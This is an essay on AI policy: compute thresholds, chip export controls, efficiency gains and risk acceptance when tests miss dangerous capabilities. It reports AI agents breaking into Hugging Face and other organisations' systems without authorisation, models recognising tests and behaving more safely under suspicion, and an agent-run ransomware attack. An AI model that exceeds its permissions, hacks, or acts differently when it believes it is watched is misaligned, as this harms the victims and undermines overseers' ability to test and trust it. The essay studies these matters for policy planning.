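A law on publishing weights restricts a model only after it has been trained. Governments can act earlier by controlling training compute, which they measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips working together for months. Few companies make those chips, and the data centres that house them use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Developers also have to plan the size of a run in advance, so a regulator can ask about it before there is a model to test.

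Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model will be able to do. It also gets less useful every year, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute.

### Reporting rules and licences

Under a reporting rule, a developer tells the government about any training run above a set number of operations. The rule doesn't block the run, but officials learn who is building a large model while they still have time to arrange tests. Under a licensing rule, the developer also needs permission to start. The government can refuse or set conditions, such as guarding the weights and finishing outside tests before release.

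The European Union's existing threshold for training compute is 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, applies above 10^26, the same number as in the Biden administration's abandoned export rule. None of these rules requires a licence to train a model.

A reporting law can also miss an important event involving a company it covers. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California decided that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

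A low threshold imposes costs on small developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed safety threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs in November 2026. He said the threshold was about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models, and that rich laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than their smaller rivals. A regulator could meet much of this objection by requiring a short automated test at the threshold and a full review only for models that do well on it.

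### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast training is becoming more efficient. They combined many benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and related it to the number of training operations, F:

C = k ln F + b.

Here k is how much the score rises with more computing, and b is the quality of the training methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share the same methods and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same score each year with fewer operations, by a factor of

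e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

If that rate continues, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will soon take far fewer:

| | Operations needed | H100 chips for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 |
| In three years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |

(The last column assumes that Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, runs at 40% of its peak of about 10^15 operations a second.) A regulator trying to catch every run that could produce this ability would start by watching a few very large data centres, but two years later it would have to watch anyone with 900 chips.

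Chips are also getting cheaper and more plentiful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that operations per dollar increase by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Together with the sixfold gain in efficiency, that would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $13 million in one year and $1.6 million in two. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At these rates, the chips sold in one quarter could train about 15 times as many models of a given ability as the chips sold in the same quarter a year earlier.

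### Turning a shortage of computing into months

Suppose that a follower has F times less computing than the leader, and that efficiency improves by a factor g each year. The follower reaches the leader's present ability after

12 × ln F / ln g

months. With a tenfold disadvantage and a sixfold annual gain, that is about 15 months. Turned round, the formula shows that a lag of four months corresponds to a disadvantage of only 6^(4/12), or about 1.8 times.

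The results depend heavily on g, which is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got values from 1 to 50, depending on which Llama models they used. Bengio and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 2 to 6, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses 3.

| Annual gain in efficiency | Delay from a tenfold disadvantage | Disadvantage that matches a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|
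| 2 times | 40 months | 1.3 times |
| 3 times | 25 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 times | 15 months | 1.8 times |
| 50 times | 7 months | 3.7 times |

The formula also assumes that the follower's compute stays fixed, which is rarely true. Bengio and colleagues report that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If the follower's compute grew that fast too, it would gain a factor of 30 a year from chips and methods together. A tenfold compute disadvantage would delay it by only about eight months, and a four-month lag would correspond to a disadvantage of about 3.1 times.

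Another assumption is that everyone gets each new method at once. In practice, companies keep many of their methods secret, which lengthens the follower's delay. Some methods also work better at a large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves 10% on a small run but makes a large run four times as efficient. A follower limited to small runs would gain little from that technique even if it knew exactly how it worked. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for this effect and assumed the gain is the same at every scale.

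They also left out models distilled from stronger ones. Developers who use distillation can reach a given ability with less compute than these figures suggest.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that these included models that set new performance records, and that Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, adds that many of the models used considerably less and that the figure includes post-training.

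Most of the Claude models of 2026 fall below 10^26 operations, the threshold used by California and the Biden administration's export rule. A regulator relying on that threshold would have missed some of the best models in the world. Europe's lower threshold would still catch a model trained with, say, 5 × 10^25 operations. But if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could train an equally able model a year later with 8.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below Europe's threshold too.

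Sacks's estimate that frontier models take roughly 10^27 operations to train looks too high for most Claude models. Even if he is right about the very largest, an ability that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^25 in about two and a half years. The 10^25 threshold, which he considers a hundred times too low, would then be about right for catching models with that ability.

Kaplan did not say which models were above 10^26 operations. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have needed more than that. Those two also have the strongest hacking skills. The disclosure shows that a model can be at or near the frontier with less than 10^26 operations, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a model like Mythos with that little compute.

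The news should not have been a complete surprise. In early 2025, Anthropic told a writer whom Willison quotes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The company expected later models to be much bigger.

A fixed threshold therefore needs a schedule for lowering it, or a regulator with the power to change it. Lowering it sixfold a year would keep it near the same level of ability, but it would soon cover universities and small companies. Raising it fivefold a year, in line with the largest runs, would keep the burden on a few rich developers but miss a growing number of dangerous models. After two years the two thresholds would differ by a factor of 900. The lower threshold is the relevant one for the danger of open-weight models, because a better closed model does not make a hospital safer from a given attack.

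### Why efficiency helps both leaders and followers

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why falling training costs don't necessarily let small developers catch up with large ones. Greater efficiency has an "access effect", which lets more developers afford a given level of performance, and a "performance effect", which lets each developer get more from the same budget. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then, anyone could afford the 2017 result, but a company that still had $1,000 to spend could train a better model.

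In a hypothetical case, a dangerous ability takes 6 × 10^26 operations to train with today's methods. The leader can use 10^26 operations and the follower 10^25, and neither amount grows. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, the leader gets the ability after one year and the follower after about 27 months, a gap of 15 months. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will usually encounter dangerous capabilities first, and recommend that governments require them to test for those capabilities and share what they find. Most safety plans rely on this order of events.

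The leader's advantage shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so improving them further has little value. Some dangerous skills may have a ceiling too. Once a model can turn nearly every published software fix into a working attack, a stronger model adds little for an attacker, so the leader loses its advantage in that skill even if it stays ahead in general.

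A leading developer can give away its compute advantage by publishing a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them benefits from the compute used in training without owning any training chips. A licence to train a large model therefore has to include conditions on publishing its weights. Otherwise, compute controls won't stop a licensed developer from releasing the most capable open-weight model.

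### Chips, smuggling and rented computers

Export controls on chips limit how much computing power foreign developers have, whatever they train with it. In the July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei argues that without American chips, China can't build more powerful models than the United States because its domestic chip production is too limited. He thinks the controls hold back authoritarian governments and also help indirectly against misuse, by making it harder to train models outside American jurisdiction.

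By the formula above, halving a developer's computing delays it by about 4.6 months, or 2.4 months if its supply is otherwise growing fivefold a year. Even 2.4 months is most of the 93-day lag in general ability. But the developer stays a few months behind its earlier schedule and falls further behind each year only if its supply also grows more slowly.

Smuggling, which Amodei calls "rampant", weakens the controls. A developer that doubles its computing with smuggled chips regains the same 4.6 months. The controls have some effect even when enforcement is incomplete, since a developer with a quarter of the chips it wants is worse off than one with all of them.

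Chinese developers could also use advanced chips legally without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to limit this. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

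The doubling implies that Moonshot now releases a major model about every six months. If each one arrives 64 days behind the frontier, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, Moonshot's best model would be about eight months behind just before the next release. With a year between releases, it would be about 14 months behind. Defenders couldn't count on all six extra months, because another open developer might release a model in between, although Chinese rivals such as Z.ai would face the same rule. The estimate is also for a complete loss of access, and the rule was only two weeks old in early December.

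Enforcing the rule requires knowing who is renting the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. Many other owners hold the rest, and some may not check whether a customer is a front for someone else. A developer could also split its work among several providers. Splitting the main training run is awkward because its chips need to be close together, but splitting up experiments or the generation of practice data is much easier.

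Renting has one advantage over exporting for the government that controls the chips, because it can have a rented chip switched off but can't recover an exported one. If it allowed renting on condition that providers reported very large training runs, it would get some warning of the next model, whereas a complete ban pushes the same customers towards smuggled chips that nobody monitors.

### What a compute limit misses

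In distillation, a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher" model. The computing used to train the teacher doesn't count towards the student's total, so a threshold based on the size of the student's training run will underestimate the student's capabilities. Amodei says that distillation lets Chinese companies "partially evade chip bans". If their true disadvantage in computing were tenfold, for example, the formula would put them 15 months behind. Distillation could explain a much shorter lag, but so could smuggled chips, rented computers and the developers' own good methods, and the measured lag can't show how much each contributed.

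Closed developers can shut down accounts that send requests in suspicious patterns, but a distiller can spread its requests over many accounts. Anthropic's attempt in June to obstruct distillation also affected customers without their knowledge. Because a student model needs a teacher model that can already do the task, distillation can shorten the lag but can't by itself put an open-weight model ahead of every closed one.

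Further training of an existing model is a bigger problem for a zero-lag strategy. Z.ai used post-training alone to make GLM-5.3 much better at hacking. A licensing rule that applies only to training from scratch would not cover such work. A rule that adds the operations used in further training to those used to train the original model would cover it, but would also cover every hobbyist who makes a small change to a large open-weight model.

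Kaplan's figures show how much post-training can change. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same result from pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. On Anthropic's internal capability index, they scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, scored 149 on that index against 137 for GPT-4.5, though GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. (Radar Digital cautions that the tests used different set-ups.)

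Compute controls also do little to limit the use of a finished model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less, so an attacker who can wait that long does not need a data centre.

### An international cap

An international cap would slow the whole field by barring every developer, open or closed, from training a model with more than an agreed number of operations. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held fixed, better methods alone would still raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the recent rate of 0.55.

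A cap on training compute may remove the lag between closed and open-weight models. Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10^27 operations with today's methods, and that every country agrees to a cap of 10^26. If better methods cut the compute needed sixfold each year, the ability fits under the cap after about 15 months. Any closed or open-weight developer with enough chips and the right methods can then build it, so a closed model may give no warning. Defenders have 15 months to prepare, but only if someone tells them which ability to expect. To keep the ability out of reach for longer, the parties would have to lower the cap sixfold each year, to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year, which would also forbid many harmless models.

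Inspectors would face the same problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the amount of computing they monitor has to grow over time or be large from the start. backslashN considers Anthropic's disclosure very bad news for such agreements. A proposal called Plan A would make new training methods public, on the assumption that inspectors are watching every data centre large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less computing than Plan A's designers thought, unmonitored data centres could become dangerous sooner. Another user concludes that a pause under Plan A couldn't last as long.

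Nesov answers that the outcome depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that 2026 methods are about three times as efficient, so repeating it would still take about 10^26 operations. Both figures are an outsider's guesses, but the reasoning is sound. An agreement has to be strict enough to prevent the ability it targets, and the size of an average Claude model doesn't determine how strict that is.

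A cap that also covered research would last longer, because developers need computing to test new methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in methods is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

If labour stayed the same, halving the computing used for research would slow progress by about 27%. Efficiency would then improve about 3.7-fold a year instead of sixfold, and an ability that now takes ten times the capped amount of computing to train would come within the cap after 21 months instead of 15. These estimates depend on assumed exponents. Tadepalli nonetheless thinks the evidence from Anthropic favours rules that restrict research computing.

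*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing that goes to capabilities research. In its example, the share falls from 66% to 20%, and the company uses 51% to serve customers. In Tadepalli's model, that would slow progress in methods by about 42%. A great advantage of the proposal is that a company can't avoid the limit by splitting one large run into many small ones. Each company would log all its computing jobs and publish totals by purpose, so the difficulty is ensuring that companies report those purposes honestly. Dean and Larsen admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

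Limits could also use a measure other than the number of operations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories each commit to staying within a series of common limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. This would avoid the problem of rising efficiency, since better training methods lower the loss. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning done after pretraining. A limit on loss alone could push developers to do more of that training. Anthropic would rather combine tests of what finished models can do with other measures, including how well they escape monitoring. Those tests are a better guide to danger, but they require a model to test,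 so they lose the main advantage of controlling compute.

### How the controls change warning time

Compute controls have very different effects on the lag depending on whom they bind:

| Control | Lag between closed and open-weight models | Arrival of the dangerous open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | Unchanged | Unchanged, but officials may hear of it sooner |
| American licence for large runs | Shorter, if it slows closed developers more than foreign open ones | Later only for American open-weight models and for developers that rely on American ones |
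| Chip and remote-access controls on China | Longer, while the leading open developers are Chinese and the leading closed ones American | Later |
| International cap | Shorter, possibly zero | Later, as for everyone |

An American licence alone could just move the danger by handing the lead in open-weight models to developers elsewhere. Chip and remote-access controls are the only measures here that directly lengthen the lag. The illustrative defence described earlier needed six months from first detection to completion. To create a lag that long from nothing, a government would have to cut the open developers' computing to about 1/2.4 of the leader's, or to 1/5.5 if their supply is growing fivefold a year. Both figures assume a sixfold annual gain and no distillation. Well-enforced controls might achieve cuts of this size, but they would do nothing about GLM-5.3 or any other model that people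 already have.

The controls would also do little to stop an American company from publishing frontier weights, since it could buy all the chips it liked. To cover that case, the government needs to require a licence with conditions on release, or pass a separate law on publication.

Chip controls have substantial drawbacks. Chips are general-purpose, so a rule that slows a frontier laboratory may also slow a university working on weather forecasts. American chip makers lose sales, and Chinese ones gain customers and a stronger reason to improve. If the Chinese chip makers improve enough, the controls will stop working, and the American government will have less influence over what happens next. The controls also make it harder to negotiate common tests with China, and any lasting limit on the most dangerous models would need such tests. The longer lag they create benefits closed developers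 commercially, because customers who want the best model have fewer alternatives.

Compute thresholds impose little burden while they cover only a handful of companies. The burden grows as the threshold is lowered to keep covering a dangerous ability that takes less and less compute to train. A government that did this for three years would end up inspecting anyone with 150 chips, which is the kind of growing intrusion Toner warned about. It would be reasonable to keep lowering the threshold for the first year or so, while the number of data centres is manageable, and to spend that time on defences that will still work when the threshold no longer does.

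## Planning for dangerous capabilities that no test detects

Triggered defences, release gates and most testing laws depend on somebody noticing that a model is dangerous. In an undetected crossing, a model passes a capability threshold without any test or institution detecting it at the time. If the model is open-weight, people already have copies by the time anyone finds out, so planners have to decide beforehand how to handle dangers they won't be warned about.

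### How a crossing goes unseen

Sometimes a dangerous capability goes undetected because nobody tests for it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for AI that could greatly speed up research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development. For this threshold, Anthropic tests only AI research for now, partly because it is easier to assess. Tests can also leave gaps within the areas they cover. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on an open-weight coding model, calls its own chemical and biological tests "not comprehensive". Greg Brockman of OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that current models are good at so many things that people can lose track of any one capability.

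Tests can also miss dangerous capabilities because of weak elicitation. AISI ran seven models through simulated network attacks and found that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, without requiring more skill from the operator. The gains showed no sign of levelling off. In tests on seven benchmarks, including some outside hacking, more computing raised success rates by up to 25%, and newer models gained the most, according to The Decoder. A budget that was adequate for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's. A billion tokens cost about $12 at DeepSeek V4-Pro's advertised price, so even an attacker with little money can go well beyond a 100-million-token test.

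Testers also make simple mistakes. In 2024, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026).

The model may also recognise the test. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% when it did not. Two other open-weight models showed the same pattern. The pattern doesn't prove that the suspicion caused the safer behaviour. In one episode the model wrote that refusing might be the "correct" response in a simulated test, but then carried out the instruction.

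*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that recognising a test can bias results in either direction, since a model may also behave worse if it detects that its actions have no real consequences. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked on being in a test. There is less evidence on whether models conceal what they can do than on how they tend to behave. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes that testers check whether a model recognises tests and limit their claims accordingly. A developer might then report only that a model did nothing dangerous in tests it could have recognised, which is a poor basis for publishing weights.

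### Gains made after release

Users can also improve a model after its developer has finished testing it. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's exploit-writing score through post-training, but users can make large gains without changing the weights by using a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to carry out long jobs. Aspen Digital describes how Niels Provos used a harness with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, two generally available models, to reproduce flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. The security company Aisle claims similar results with open models in some programs. In a 2026 comparison by Iozzo, better harnesses closed most of the gap in finding flaws.

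The harness may not even need a skilled programmer. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models built harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from about 49% to 76%, and all 11 set-ups that built harnesses improved its performance. Anyone can do this to an open-weight model years after its release, using whatever stronger model exists by then.

The gains from elaborate harnesses may shrink as models improve. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that such harnesses still help weaker models with machine-learning work, but strong models do as well or better with a plain one. The paper suggests this is because developers now train the same skills into the model. If so, tests with a plain harness will miss the most capability in weaker models, which testers are also most likely to pass.

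Developers say little about such gains in their plans. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 25% for its explanation of how it accounts for them, although the company does say it allows for the tools an attacker might add.

If each of the four causes had a 10% chance of hiding a given crossing, and they were independent, the chance that at least one would hide it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. (The 10% is invented.)

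### What OpenAI missed

After the break-in at Hugging Face, Brockman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated its own models' hacking ability, even though it has far more money and skill than most testers. There had been signs of that ability. Epoch AI notes that when the company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model found several previously unknown flaws in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices. At least part of the problem was therefore interpreting the results, which more tests would not necessarily have solved.

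Anthropic had also missed three cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. It found them when it reviewed its own hacking tests after the break-in. The earliest dated from April, according to Aspen Digital, so it had gone unrecognised for at least eleven weeks.

### Accepting a risk on purpose or by default

Some models will gain dangerous capabilities that no test detects, so every government, company and hospital accepts some of this risk. An organization accepts it by default unless it has written down its reasons, set aside a budget for the consequences and named a person responsible for the result.

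A hospital group might decide to assume that criminals can already download a model able to break into its older equipment. It can't replace the equipment for three years, so it accepts the risk, spends $250,000 a year on separate networks and tested backups, and makes its chief information officer responsible. It will review the decision every six months, or immediately after an attack on a similar hospital. Until an attack, the group looks the same as one that has the same equipment but has never discussed the risk.

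A reorganisation can easily leave it unclear who is responsible for assessing dangerous capabilities. When OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, it gave biology and hacking risks separate owners, but in August it still had not said who signs off on capability assessments, according to The Next Web.

### Anthropic's revised policy

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic reasoned that the risk depends on every developer, and that if one paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

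Anthropic has newly committed to delay development and deployment if it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In February, "highly capable" meant able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Under a separate commitment, if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own measures are at least as strong.

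Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in July and was still current on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). It keeps the clause about the lead and adds that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so.

The clause may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic told investors that, based on the future models it expects, it had met the policy's threshold for AI research. (Its assessment of Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, found that this model had not met the threshold.) But clear evidence that no competitor is close will be hard to get while the leading American companies are, as Amodei puts it, rarely more than a few months apart. If an open-weight developer were level with Anthropic, Anthropic would have no lead and the commitment would not apply. Anthropic could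 still choose to wait, as it did when it postponed training its next model.

On the whole, Anthropic's policy resembles a deliberate decision to accept the risk. The company has published its reasons and must issue a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and a named officer approve each report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve it too. The company must also say when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from models others have released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

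The budget is the policy's weak part. The policy makes an officer responsible for securing "sufficient resources" to carry it out, but it sets no sum for the people outside the company who would bear the harm. It also doesn't define how many months make a lead significant, so an outsider can't tell when the commitment has lapsed.

### What planners can do without detection

A planner who can't rely on capability tests can instead look for the effects of dangerous capabilities and prepare for attacks without knowing which model is behind them.

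| Measure | Signal | How late it comes |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for harms | More attacks, or attacks of a new kind | After the first victims, and months later if the rise is small |
| Require incident reports | Accidents and near misses at developers and their customers | Days after discovery, if the law sets a deadline |
| Trace attacks | The method, and sometimes the model | Days to months, or never |
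| Rehearse responses | Weak points in the defenders' own plans | Before an attack, but with no sign of a crossing |
| Secure recovery | The measured time needed to restore service | Before an attack, but with no sign of a crossing |
| Assign liability | Claims, court findings and insurance prices | Often years |

An increase in harms can take months to detect unless it is large. Suppose a country normally records 50 serious break-ins a month and a new model raises the number to 60. Chance alone typically moves a monthly count of 50 up or down by about seven, so one month at 60 is weak evidence of a change. After four months the total would be 240 instead of 200, a difference of nearly three times the usual variation, and officials could be fairly confident that something had changed. A doubling to 100 would be obvious in the first month. In both cases, officials would still need to rule out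 other causes, such as better reporting.

New kinds of attack can be more informative than the total number of attacks. Aspen Digital lists two from 2026. In May, Google identified and stopped what it believed was an AI-developed attack on a previously unknown flaw. About two months later, the security company Sysdig described ransomware run from start to finish by an AI agent, which rewrote its own attack code in 31 seconds. These cases show what attackers are doing, regardless of how the models score on benchmarks.

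Incident reports can come before any criminal harm, because accidents during testing may reveal an ability that attackers don't have yet. A reporting law should cover near misses, such as a model that gets out of its test environment without doing damage. It should also require companies to search their old records, since Anthropic found its April case only when it went looking. A high reporting threshold lets important incidents go unreported, and California's was too high to cover the Hugging Face break-in. For dangers that cross borders, Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards an incident hotline with China.

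Tracing probably can't work much better than it did in the Hugging Face case. The agents were active from July 9 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, seven days after the first action, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source on July 21, twelve days after the first action. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the security company CrowdStrike then checked key findings, while the research groups METR and Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour. All of them could use the developer's records. If a criminal runs an open-weight model on private hardware, no provider has a log, and investigators may be able to identify the model only if they seize the computer.

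A rehearsal should use an attack that moves faster than people can meet to decide on a response. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Chris Krebs, a former director of CISA, asks whether an organisation can spot an AI operating inside its network and shut it down fast. A company can test both in an afternoon by running an authorised agent on a copy of its systems, and it should test recovery the same way.

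Liability works mainly because people act on the claims they expect. A court's judgement comes far too late to warn anyone, but an insurer that expects to pay claims may raise its premiums or ask for tested backups beforehand. To pursue an open-weight developer, victims also have to show which model the attacker used, so liability is weaker when attacks are hard to trace to a model.

### Comparing the cost of a defence with the harm it prevents

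A standing defence is worth buying, on a simple view, if its yearly cost c is less than the yearly probability of harm p multiplied by the loss it avoids, A:

c < p × A.

Take the hospital group above and suppose it has a 10% chance of a serious attack each year. An attack would cost $10 million without the defence and $4 million with it, so A is $6 million. The expected saving is $600,000 a year and the defence costs $250,000, so it is worth buying. (All these figures are invented.)

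An undetected crossing changes p. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a dangerous open-weight model is already in circulation unnoticed, and that it would triple the chance of an attack to 30%. Then

p = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%,

and the expected saving rises to $840,000. But the defence pays for itself at any p above about 4.2%, so the hospital group should buy it whether or not the crossing has happened. Spending on better detection would not change this decision.

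The method suits harms of this kind because there are many of them and each is limited. At a 10% annual rate, 1,000 such hospitals would suffer about 100 attacks a year, usually between 80 and 120. If the estimate is badly wrong, planners will see it in the records within a year or two, and the hospitals that were attacked will still be operating and able to apply what was learned.

The same sum for an engineered pandemic looks just as precise but gives almost no guidance. Suppose a defence costs $1 billion a year and would avoid $10 trillion of loss:

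| Yearly chance of an attack | Expected saving per year | Verdict | Chance of a century without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | Buy | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | Break even | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | Don't buy | 99.9% |

Nobody knows which row is right, and nobody can learn this from experience in time, because a quiet century would be likely in all three. The average is also misleading because a society gets only one outcome and may not recover from it. A hospital regulator, by contrast, sees a hundred attacks a year and can offset bad months with good ones. If the harm to society were permanent, any figure for the loss would be too small.

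For such risks, a government could instead set the highest yearly probability it will tolerate and look for the cheapest combination of measures that would plausibly keep the risk below that limit. It would still be guessing at the probability, but it would have to state the limit openly, and it could start with measures that are worth having even in ordinary years, such as cleaner indoor air.

### The case for acceptance and the objection to it

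Aspen Digital provides much of the case for acceptance when the threat is hacking. It doubts that restrictions on closed models still help, and argues that defenders have advantages over attackers: legitimate access to their own systems, more computing power and far more people. It admits that these count for little until somebody trains the people and puts the computers to work. A planner who stops waiting for a warning can spend the money on this training and computing, which will be useful against models that no one has tested.

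The objection to accepting the risk is that it relies on learning from harm, and some harms leave no chance to learn. If the first sign that a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold is an epidemic, a fast incident report would help little, and nobody can withdraw the weights. The people who accept the risk are also rarely the ones who suffer from it. A developer may publish its reasons for releasing a model, but patients in a hospital on another continent have not agreed to take the risk.

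Supporters of acceptance reply that even a strict policy will miss some models that cross a threshold. A licence or a release gate still relies on tests, with the weaknesses described above. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who expects that no amount of investment will fix these weaknesses in the foreseeable future. Zhang also quotes Anthropic, which warned in February that clearly ruling out that a model has reached its next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible".

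This reply is right about detection, but it doesn't show that restrictions are useless. If testers would catch eight of ten dangerous models before publication, dropping the tests would let all ten out instead of two. The reply does show that a government with strict release rules still needs defences against the two that testers miss. For computer break-ins, which hospitals and companies can survive and study, it is reasonable to accept those misses if someone has the responsibility and budget to deal with them. For pathogens, even one miss could be too many, so the defences have to be in place whatever the tests find.
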